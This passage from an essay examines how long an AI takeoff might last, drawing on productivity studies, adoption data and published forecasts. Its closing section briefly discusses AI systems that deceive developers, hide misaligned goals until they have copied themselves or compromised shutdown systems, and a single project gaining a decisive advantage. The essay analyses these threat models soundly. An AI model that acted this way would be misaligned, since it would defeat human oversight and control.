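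Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of AI methods, the development of products and the spread of those products, each of which has its own timescale. In slides on the essay, Narayanan used programming as an example. A language model is an invention, and an AI code editor is a product. In early adoption, individuals make simple apps with the editor. In the last stage, adaptation, people change how they do things, perhaps by having software made to suit each of them. Models can improve within months without shortening the later stages.

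Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that adoption in these areas lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators limit its speed. They also distrust test scores as a guide to economic effect. They cite a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers examined its use in a hospital. In a May 2025 follow-up, they argued that no capability threshold would bring sudden impacts, not even artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

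The Substack writer oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepted that they were probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. But she argued that gradual early impacts don't show that AI is continuous with past technologies, or that its impacts will stay gradual. The hyperbolic curve that falls behind steady doubling until its last week is an extreme example of her point.

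Narayanan and Kapoor conceded part of this objection in *Common Ground between AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which they wrote with forecasters who expect a much faster transition. They agreed that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it in the near future. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether such a system is coming soon. The comparison with electricity was still central to how they presented the thesis in January 2026, when Authors Alliance's *Future Knowledge live recording* (2026) announced a public conversation with Kapoor.

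This account of adoption also fits some users much better than others. A hospital buying a diagnostic system needs evidence, approval, training and someone to accept liability. An AI company that wants to use its new model for research needs almost none of these. Its engineers built the model and can start using it before the public hears of it, and if it makes a mistake they can usually run the experiment again. The feedback loop that matters most to an intelligence explosion, using AI to improve AI, therefore depends on the users with the shortest adoption delays.

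### More hypotheses than tests

Delays in testing are now visible in ordinary science. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection.

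Checking AI's work also takes time. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, cites Codreanu's finding that 89 percent of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking its output. For 46 percent, checking takes more than a quarter of the saving, which would be over an hour and three-quarters if they saved seven hours. Hall also notes that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. All the answers are self-reports, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial were badly wrong about whether AI had saved them time. Scientists probably know better whether they have a backlog of untested ideas than how many hours they have saved.

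A backlog of untested ideas can grow even while testing and discovery speed up. Suppose a laboratory used to have 20 ideas a year and test 10, and with AI has 100 ideas and tests 12. Its backlog grows almost nine times as fast as before, although it is running more experiments. It matters more whether the laboratory now picks better ideas to test. If its tests succeed twice as often, it makes more than twice as many discoveries with almost the same equipment.

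*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) makes this case for fields where experiments limit the speed of progress. AI can compare a new hypothesis with more past results than any one researcher could, and so improve the design of the next experiment. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) adds that the simulations and model calls used to choose what to test also take time, energy and computing power. Google's Co-Scientist uses AI agents to debate and rank biomedical hypotheses, but human experts still chose which ones to test in the laboratory.

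Scientists currently leave much of this potential unused. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, examined more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. In an accompanying survey, 98 percent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Their optimism may be justified, but all of these scientists had signed up for a special ChatGPT plan. Faster reading and writing will also do little for a project that is waiting for a laboratory.

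#### Proteins designed by a language model

OpenAI's protein work shows more exactly what still needs a laboratory. In November 2026, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Specialized biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to make.

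*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the laboratory tested 322 designs and detected binding in 35 (10.9 percent), with at least one success for every target. The specialized design model RFdiffusion had a success rate of 19 percent in its original paper, though on different tests. The language model did better at revising proteins that already worked. When it redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, 128 of the 182 new sequences still bound to their targets.

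Kaehler's basic point holds, because nobody could have told the 35 successes from the 287 failures without making the proteins. But the laboratory could test many designs at once. If designs succeed or fail independently at a success rate of 10.9 percent, a batch of 26 has about a 95 percent chance of containing at least one that binds, so one round of testing is usually enough.

Better design software has already greatly reduced the amount of testing needed. Watson and colleagues (2023), who built RFdiffusion, put its success rate at about a hundred times that of their earlier method. For a 95 percent chance of at least one success, a laboratory would need nearly 1,600 designs at a success rate of 0.19 percent, but only 15 at 19 percent. In the earlier formula for test cycles, this improvement reduced the number of tests but did not change the speed of each.

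Whether a protein binds to its target is one of the quickest things to test about a new medicine. Researchers still have to find out whether the protein is stable, whether it does anything useful in the body and whether it harms people. If a trial has to follow patients for two years, better protein design helps only by making the trial more likely to succeed.

#### Laboratories without people

AI might also take over the testing, but the Stanford biomedical data scientist James Zou, who works on automated research, told Hall that automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder to automate. The equipment can also be prohibitively expensive. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes experimental validation as expensive and slow, and found that AI's clearest breakthroughs tended to come in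 fields that already had good data.

Robots would remove only some of the delays in a laboratory. They could work at night, prepare samples without a technician and start the next experiment as soon as the last one ended. If people take five days to set up and interpret a two-day reaction, full automation could cut the cycle from seven days to a little over two. If the experiment is a six-month mouse study, saving the same five days would make little difference. The survey of scientists combines both kinds of delay in one backlog, so we can't use it to work out how much of the backlog robots could clear.

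### More code than finished software

Software is a better test of delays outside the laboratory because it needs no physical experiments. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026 as they adopted successive kinds of AI tool. The first kind, which completed the line a programmer was typing, raised coding activity by about 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to about 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone until they finish a task brought it to about 180 percent.

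Developers using AI released more software, but the increase was much smaller than the increase in the code they wrote. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that developers with AI started 50 percent more projects and released 30 percent more software. *到处都是AI，到底生产力在哪儿* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that developers with agents that work alongside them wrote 741 percent more lines of code and submitted 65 percent more pull requests (batches of changes offered for review), but released only 20 percent more software.

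The number of new apps rose too, but their total use in the first three months after release stayed flat across four app stores. AI may have added mainly poor apps, or people may have had no time for more good ones. If the second explanation is right, users' attention is a bottleneck that producing more software cannot remove.

Demirer and colleagues estimated that the elasticity of substitution between AI-assisted coding and the human work that follows it is 0.25. This number measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. At zero, extra code is useless without extra reviewing, and at 0.25 it helps only slightly more than that. For illustration, let *C* be the amount of code and *H* the amount of later work, such as reviewing and releasing it. If both start at 1 and matter equally, the standard formula gives

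output = (½ × *C*^(−3) + ½ × *H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

| Amount of code | Amount of later work | Finished output |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | Unchanged | 1.24 times |
| Unlimited | Unchanged | 1.26 times |
| 2.8 times | 1.5 times | 1.80 times |
| 2.8 times | 2 times | 2.27 times |

With 180 percent more code and the same amount of later work, output rises by 24 percent. Even infinitely fast coding would add only another two percentage points. But if AI also doubled the amount of later work that gets done, output would more than double. These figures assume equal weights, but the pattern holds for other weights. As in the growth models, removing a bottleneck can make output jump, so small gains from AI in 2026 are weak evidence that gains will stay small once AI can also review, combine and release software reliably.

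*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found the same bottleneck with different data. It used records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. After adopting agents, firms produced 30 percent more lines of code, but the increase in completed tasks was small and could have been due to chance. The data ruled out a rise in output of more than 12 percent. Reviewers took longer, left more comments and sent back a larger share of the code for revision.

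Those records end in March 2026. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.5 months, agents by December could complete tasks about six times as long as in March. This could ease or worsen the bottleneck, depending on how much of the reviewing AI could do, because agents that only wrote longer programs would give human reviewers more to read.

One company tried to shorten the delay by ordering its developers to double their output with AI. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He and colleagues followed 802 of those developers. The number of pull requests per developer doubled, and the share of changes that the company later had to undo didn't rise. This is good evidence that a determined firm can change how it works much faster than factory owners rebuilt for electricity. It is weaker evidence that the output of useful software doubled, because a pull request is an intermediate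 step and developers told to produce twice as many can make each one smaller.

AI research involves a lot of programming, so these bottlenecks probably affect AI companies too. Their researchers have to check code and interpret experiments, and Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code did not mean eight times as much research. But an AI company can benefit from an improved training program without attracting new users, because it can run the program and measure the result itself. The flat use of new apps is therefore weak evidence about the feedback loop inside AI laboratories, but the shortage of reviewers is directly relevant to it.

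### Use at work

AI is spreading quickly by the standards of earlier technologies, but most people use it lightly. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and that 16 percent used it daily. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that only a quarter of US businesses in the Census Bureau's survey used AI, though more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms did. The two figures are compatible because most businesses are small, while most employees work for larger ones. Some employees also use AI without their employer having decided to adopt it.

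Within about four years of ChatGPT making language models widely available at the end of 2022, a quarter of businesses were using them or some other kind of AI. Electric motors supplied less than a twentieth of factory power seventeen years after Edison's station opened. The comparison favours AI, because a business counts as a user if it does anything at all with the technology, whereas David's figure measures how much of the work motors did. A firm counts even if its staff only occasionally ask a chatbot to improve an email, but a factory that had electric lights and still ran its machines on steam would add nothing to David's figure.

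Profits also suggest that few businesses have reorganized around AI. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was unchanged at 37 percent. The measure is crude because it counts small and large effects equally, and it may miss savings that companies have to pass on to customers because their competitors also use AI. But if AI were already transforming most companies, more of them would probably report an effect on profit.

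Researchers have adopted AI faster than most workers. Aiken et al. (2026) cite a worldwide survey in which 58 percent of researchers used AI tools in their work in 2025, up from 37 percent a year earlier, although only 27 percent thought they had adequate training. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, nearly half the scientists used AI every day, about three times the share Gallup found among employees in general. The samples differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is large. Averages for the whole economy therefore understate how quickly AI is entering the work that produces new technology.

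AI is changing while people adopt it, so adoption figures are a less reliable guide to the length of the transition than they would be for a technology that changed little during adoption, such as the electric motor. A business that spends three years reorganizing around an AI assistant may find at the end that an agent can do the whole job. This could slow adoption, because managers might wait for the next version. It could also let businesses skip steps, since a system that can learn a job from written instructions requires less reorganization than one that staff must learn to operate. No survey yet separates these effects.

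### Electricity, chips and construction

AI also depends on an industry that can grow only as fast as it can build. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under governments' stated policies, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge* (2026) gives a 2025 figure of about 485 terawatt-hours. Together, these figures imply growth of nearly 16 percent a year, or a doubling in a little under five years.

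The agency said growth was limited by delays in connecting data centres to the grid and by shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging, which joins processors and memory into a working unit. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data centres than the grids can now support, and they won't build all of them.

If electricity use kept doubling at that rate, it would rise about eighteenfold in twenty years. Computing power would grow faster, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. But if AI could improve only by using more power, this growth rate would make the transition long, and doubling times would not keep getting shorter. The growth in electricity use is the best physical evidence for a takeoff lasting decades.

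This evidence is about the world's total, but a single company can grow much faster. It can outbid others for chips, or move the ones it has from serving customers to research. A company that uses a tenth of its computers for research could in principle increase its research computing tenfold without building anything, though it would lose its revenue from customers. It could also find software that gets more out of each chip, even with a fixed electricity supply.

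Once AI could do more of the work, the length of physical delays would depend on their causes. A data centre may wait years for a grid connection because other projects are ahead of it in a queue, because officials have to approve a power line, or because the factory that makes transformers has too many orders. Governments could shorten the first two waits in an emergency, and AI could prepare the applications and engineering studies now. Shortening the third may require a new transformer factory, which needs land, machines and skilled workers. Capable robots might eventually build one much faster than people do, but existing factories would first have to make enough of those robots to matter. Today's construction times are a fair guide to the early years of a transition, when people would still do nearly all of this work, but they would be a poor guide once robots could replace the builders.

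## Forecasts of how long the transition will take

Forecasters have published many dates for the arrival of human-level AI but few estimates of how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. Dates are easier to check because forecasters can see whether they were right once the year passes, but nobody can score an estimate of a takeoff's length until the takeoff has finished.

Forecasters also measure the transition from different starting points. Bostrom counted from human-level AI. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, focused on an earlier period, which begins when AI is below human level but already has a huge impact and ends when AI can do essentially all cognitive tasks. A forecaster could, without contradiction, expect the earlier period to last twenty years and the later one six months.

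### Vinge's dates and his ranking

In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave dates because another writer had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within the next thirty. Greater-than-human intelligence did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away.

Vinge was much less definite about the length of the transition. In September 1998 he ranked the possibilities for the Extropians email list, though he said it was "really foolish" to bet. He put a very hard takeoff first, and expected it to come from a large number of small connected computers. His second possibility was that there would be no singularity, because people would never learn to manage complicated software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", in which humanity and its machines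 form a single organism. He thought Metaman would probably have a very gentle takeoff.

The ranking contains no probabilities. Because it lists at least five possibilities, Vinge could have considered a very hard takeoff the most likely outcome and still given it much less than a 50% chance.

### How often technologies jump

History offers a rough check on expectations of a sudden takeoff. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for abrupt jumps in past technologies. It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend the progress came. Suppose a technology had been gaining two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. If a new invention takes it to 800, it has made a hundred years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it covered at least a century of progress, and robust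 if the new point was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend.

The group examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twelve of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, and ten events accounted for all of these jumps. Nuclear weapons, for example, produced roughly seven thousand years' worth of progress at once in the energy released per unit weight of explosive. Neither of the two AI trends had a jump worth more than ten years of progress. The ratings of the best chess programs had no such jump from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, did not count as one either, though the group had only two earlier years of results for comparison.

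Twelve out of 38 is almost certainly too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* used a different set of 50 technologies, estimated that about four would show a large and robust jump, and suggested that even this might be too many. The average trend in the AI Impacts study had about one such jump per thousand years, or roughly a 2 percent chance in any twenty-year period. That figure is also doubtful, since some of the trends include centuries when very little happened.

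Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the curve the researcher expected. Across two measures, the size of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped more than ten years ahead of a linear or exponential trend seventeen times, but never that far ahead of a hyperbolic one. The *Great Eastern*, a very large civilian ship, was about 400 years early on an exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years early on a hyperbolic one. The study therefore can't rule out a sudden rise at the end of a hyperbolic curve, because that rise would be part of the trend.

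A jump in one measure may not transform anything quickly, either. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, increased the speed of sending a message across the ocean by as much as two thousand more years of progress at the previous rate would have. The cable failed within weeks, and lasting service began only in 1866.

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts judged the default chance of a jump in progress to be quite low and found the arguments that AI is an exception uncompelling, "but not decisively so". This is reasonable evidence against assuming that a takeoff will last days, but it gives almost no help in choosing between a two-year transition and a twenty-year one.

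### How *AI 2027* arrived at one year

The best-known recent forecast of a takeoff's length accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that a superhuman coder would exist in March 2027 and estimated how much later superintelligence would arrive. They divided the period into steps and guessed how long each would take human researchers without AI or additional computing power for training. They then guessed how much AI would speed up the work, using a multiplier defined as the number of weeks of unaided research that equals one week of research with AI.

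| Milestone | Multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: matches the best human at the coding in AI research, but faster and cheaper | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher: matches the best human at all of AI research | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human at AI research | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
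| Superintelligence: vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

The four years in the first row leave out a 15 percent chance that the superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher.

The central estimates add up to 118 years of human research. If the multiplier rises by a steady percentage within each step, the three steps take about five, three and a half, and two months, for a total of about ten months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation, which also accounted for their uncertainty, gave a median of about a year.

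The multiplier matters far more than the amount of work. If it stayed at 5, the same 118 years of research would take nearly 24 years. A takeoff could therefore last twenty years even with superhuman AI, if that AI sped research up only about sixfold, perhaps because experiments took up the rest of the time.

Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that a superhuman coder would make coding about a hundred times faster but overall progress only five times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experimental results and decide what to try next. They relied most on AI researchers' answers about hypothetical situations to estimate the multiplier of 25, and nobody has observed a multiplier of 250 or 2,000.

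Their ranges were wide. For the last step, the 80 percent range for the time human researchers would need ran from 2.4 years to a million years. The range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100, so a forecast with a median of one year also gave at least a 10 percent chance to a takeoff of more than seventy years. The chance of such a long takeoff depends partly on assuming that computing power for training would stop growing. In December 2025 they added a warning that the forecast relied heavily on intuitive judgment.

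### What the later revisions changed

That month the group replaced its model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the median date for full automation of coding three to five years later. The main reason was that the old model had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before then, partly because of a bug. The old model also didn't properly account for improvements becoming harder to find.

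The forecast takeoff also became longer, for a different reason. The new model gives most weight to research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the old model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the one before if only taste improved. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months at the old ratio and 13 years at the new one.

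The model's actual forecasts differ less than this because the model also includes growth in computing power and further automation of coding. But nobody has measured the ratio directly, and its value was uncertain enough that the doublings got faster in 38 percent of the simulations.

In the new model, takeoff starts with an "automated coder", which can replace a company's whole coding staff. With Lifland's settings, superintelligence followed within one year in 26 percent of simulations and within three years in 43 percent. Lifland raised these figures to 30 and 60 percent in his own forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. The 17-point increase in the three-year figure is larger than many of the differences between published forecasts, so his final figures are better read as informed opinion than as results of the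 model.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved its forecasts about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reasons were faster growth in METR's time horizons and the quality of new coding agents. Faster progress in 2026 persuaded the forecasters that the transition would start sooner, but it gave them little new information about how long it would last, and they changed their takeoff settings very little.

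In a later 2026 update, the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of the likelihood of very fast takeoffs by accounting for the time needed to train a new model before a software improvement can take effect. One of the forecasters still thought that AI's help with hardware would make takeoffs of five years or more "quite unlikely". That estimate covered the time until AI matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, which is an easier goal than superintelligence.

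The same update compared events with *AI 2027* and found that progress was running at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. That is accurate enough for a detailed forecast to justify taking the group's dates seriously. But the comparison covers only the approach to automated research, so it doesn't test the estimate of one year for what happens afterwards. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on takeoff than on dates, and in December 2025 he expected little evidence on takeoff speed in the following year.

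#### Why the gap between two dates can mislead

In AXRP's *50* (2026), an AI safety podcast episode, Lifland gave a median of two years from automated coder to superintelligence, with an 80th percentile of ten years or perhaps a little more. The episode came out in August 2026, but the dates he gave match his forecasts from before the spring revision.

Lifland also warned against estimating the length of a takeoff by subtracting one median date from another. His medians were 2032 for an automated coder and 2035 for AI that outperforms top experts, but his median for the time between them was only about a year and a quarter.

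For example, suppose a forecaster thinks the takeoff is equally likely to start in 2028, 2030 or 2040. Whatever the starting date, it has a two-in-three chance of lasting one year and a one-in-three chance of lasting ten. The median start is 2030 and the median length is one year, but the median finish is 2038. Someone who saw only the two median dates would think the forecaster expected an eight-year takeoff.

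A few very late or very long possibilities can make a forecaster's published dates look like a prediction of a slow transition. Subtracting one survey's median from another's is even less reliable, because the respondents and definitions may also differ.

### Erdil's case for decades

Erdil (2025) makes the clearest recent case for a long wait in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, written for Epoch AI. His median estimate was about twenty years until AI could do all remote work, meaning any job a person could do from home. He gave about a 30 percent chance that this would happen within ten.

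Erdil began by estimating that remote workers around the world earn about $20 trillion a year. If the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its recent percentage rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. Erdil thought growth would slow well before then, as it had for internet companies after the 1990s. He expected the growth rate to fall by about 30 percent with each doubling of revenue.

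Erdil also calculated that if the price of computing kept falling and the world spent $10 trillion a year on it, in twenty years data centres would have about ten times the estimated computing power of all human brains. He regarded this as a natural point for AI's work to overtake people's in economic importance. This timing depends on AI needing about as much computing power as a brain to do the same job, which he admitted was uncertain.

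Erdil doubted that AI could set off runaway progress by improving its own software, because research also needs data and computing power for experiments. He gave about a 10 percent chance that, within a decade, progress in algorithms would become ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of computers no more than doubled. But he thought a broader economic singularity was quite plausible once AI had automated much of the economy.

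His twenty years is therefore a forecast of when AI will match people at remote work, and he did not say how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence. Much of those twenty years might count as a slow takeoff under Open Philanthropy's definition, but under Bostrom's the takeoff would only be starting when they end.

*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports another forecast from Erdil, a median of at least 30 to 35 years before economic growth in the United States exceeds 5 percent. The medians of the two forecasts differ by roughly ten or fifteen years, but, as before, that difference is not necessarily the median time between full automation of remote work and rapid growth.

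Erdil's figures are best treated as his view in 2025, before the faster progress of 2026. He has since left Epoch AI. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $10 billion by early 2026 and was still growing about tenfold a year. That growth shows no sign of the slowdown that Erdil's longer estimate depends on, although one company's growth doesn't refute a forecast about a whole industry. His point about experiments and data is stronger because it doesn't rely on a revenue trend.

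Erdil's opinion wasn't typical even at Epoch AI. In *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, his colleague Matthew Barnett described himself and Erdil as the organization's opposite poles. Researchers there worked from much the same data but disagreed, mainly about which trends to extend and which bottlenecks would matter.

### What researchers said in surveys

Surveys reduce the risk of relying on a few unusually confident people, though most include only questions about dates. AI Impacts has run several large surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, the median date was 2047 for machines that could outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. These milestones are so similar that the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by the wording of the questions, and most respondents had probably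 not thought much about either milestone.

That survey also included a question about an argument much like Good's, that if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. About half of those asked gave the argument at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct. This is evidence that many AI researchers took rapid acceleration seriously, but not of how long they expected the step to superintelligence to take.

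Respondents to the 2022 edition of the survey estimated how likely machines were to be vastly better than people at all professions within two years, and within thirty years, of reaching human level. The median answers were 10 percent and 60 percent. If the probability rose evenly between those two points, it would reach 50 percent after about 24 years, and a takeoff of between 15 and 25 years would have about an 18 percent chance. The even rise is an assumption, since the survey didn't cover the years in between. Respondents answered before ChatGPT came out, so their views may have changed a lot.

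#### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the largest continuing survey, which is run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Each month the panel collects forecasts from computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events.

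Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* reports that the experts gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23 percent chance. In that scenario, AI outperforms people in software engineering and independently makes major medical advances, such as better cancer treatments. The experts also expected AI to assist with 18 percent of working hours in the United States by then, up from 4.1 percent. These forecasts cover what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it, but not how long it will take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence.

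In some of the panel's longer forecasts, AI changes the world very little. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey from late 2025. The median expert expected the share of new employees at the top 15 technology companies with a year's experience or less to stay near its current level of about 7 percent until 2040. The median expert also expected leading AI companies to be worth $32 million per employee in 2040, up from $14.2 million. Either forecast is hard to reconcile with superintelligence running those companies by then. The median expert may have expected superintelligence after 2040, or may not have considered its effects when answering a question about hiring.

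The panel's record gives some reason to expect faster progress than the panel forecasts. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming test would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems and that earlier models had together solved three of them, so GPT-5.2's five correct answers added only two to the total. The institute had found similar underestimates on three other tests.

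In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* again covered the date of AGI and added questions about METR's time horizons and AI's overall effect on society. To learn how long forecasters expect the transition to take, the institute would have to ask the same people to suppose that AI had reached a defined human level, then give the chance of superintelligence within one, five, twenty years and so on.

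### How many forecasters expect about twenty years

None of the forecasters named here gave twenty years as a central estimate for the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Erdil's twenty years would end roughly when AI reaches human level. Lifland's median was two years, though he gave about a 20 percent chance to takeoffs longer than about ten years. He started counting when AI could automate coding, so part of that time would come before AI matched people at everything else.

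Another member of the AI Futures Project allowed a similar chance of a long takeoff. He capped each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years, or set no cap, with an equal chance of each. At most a quarter of his simulations could therefore take more than ten years, even to reach the easier goal of matching top experts.

The published surveys don't show what share of researchers would choose something near twenty years. They give the median probability at fixed points, and the same median could come from many people who expect about twenty years or from a mix of people who expect two years and people who expect a century. The 2022 answers are still the best evidence that AI researchers once commonly expected a takeoff lasting decades. The recent forecasts of a year or two come from a much smaller group that has studied the question in more detail. Lifland told AXRP that slower takeoffs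 were in some cases harder to analyze and felt less pressing, because people could deal with them later. That may be one reason so few detailed forecasts describe them.

The AI Futures Project's current forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible, so they don't account for deliberate delay. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research as the end of 2028. But in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario written as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments act to postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Someone could therefore accept the group's short technical forecast and still expect the transition to take a decade or more, if governments were able and willing to slow it down.

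## Arguments on whether a slower transition is safer

Vinge thought speed would largely determine whether the singularity went well. In the 2005 slides that defined the two kinds of takeoff, he called a hard takeoff "a Very Bad Thing" and found it very difficult to be optimistic about one. He compared its onset to an avalanche or an earthquake, probably too abrupt for anyone to plan a response. He imagined one starting as the side effect of an innocent experiment, or at the height of a military arms race. He saw many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff, although any change as large as the rise of humankind made him nervous.

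Vinge doubted that governments could make the takeoff soft by forbidding research. In 1993 he had argued that automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a ban merely lets someone else get them first. In 2005 he suggested improving human intelligence as well as AI, so that researchers could keep up. He conceded that this might not slow the transition, but said more people would be able to think about what was happening and exert some control over it. His friend Mike Gannis objected that human brains were shaped by millions of years of violent evolution, and that machines designed from scratch might be less destructive. Vinge acknowledged the danger and hoped to reduce it by keeping the research public and sharing its benefits widely.

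### What people could do with the time

If AI improves gradually, the first systems that try to deceive their developers will probably do it badly. Developers could then learn about the problem years before any system could deceive them well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes these early warnings as a main attraction of the slower path, on which weaker AI transforms the world before human-level AI arrives. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, includes the argument that if the physical need for infrastructure rules out a fast takeover, society will have time to observe, debate and respond.

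A slower transition could also let developers test their safety methods on weaker systems first. If they built one generation of AI a year, twenty years would give them about twenty chances to find out which methods worked, while a four-day takeoff might give them none. But success with a weak system doesn't guarantee success with a strong one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compares today's AI developers to a car manufacturer that can recall a faulty model, but warns that a more capable system with the wrong goals could behave well during training and afterwards, and reveal those goals only once it had copied itself or compromised the systems meant to shut it down. Extra rounds of testing would help much less if the fault stayed hidden in all of them.

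Governments also need time to understand AI, pass laws to regulate it and hire people who can enforce them. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of how fast a regulator should let a new technology spread, finds that waiting gives people time to learn how harmful the technology is and to work on reducing the harm. The model allows for harms that become harder to reduce as the technology spreads. If AI's harms are like this, a year of delay is worth more while few people depend on AI. A twenty-year transition in which everyone came to rely on AI in the first two years would then lose much of the benefit of being slow.

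A slower transition might also keep rival projects similar in capability. None could then easily impose its will on the others, and each could check the others' safety claims.

### Whether a small lead could be decisive

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) disputed the idea that a slow transition would keep rivals in balance. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to take over the world. Kokotajlo assumed, as Christiano expected, that the AI transition would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast. He still gave at least a 30 percent chance that a single project would gain this advantage, whether or not it used it to take over.

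Citing military history, he claimed that several times in the past three centuries, the strongest country could probably have defeated the entire world of thirty years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress ran 10 times as fast, a lead equivalent to thirty years would take three years to build up, and at 100 times as fast it would take less than four months. Technology projects often have leads of that length.

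A project could know more than any rival without inventing more than everyone else combined, because it could use all the public discoveries and keep its own discoveries secret. Kokotajlo expected spies to be too slow to prevent this. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

If a twenty-year transition contained a century of ordinary progress, its average pace would be five times normal, and a six-year lead would be equivalent to a thirty-year lead at the normal pace. Few projects are six years ahead of their rivals. But if progress followed a hyperbolic curve, the pace near the end would be far above the average, and a lead of weeks might then be equivalent.

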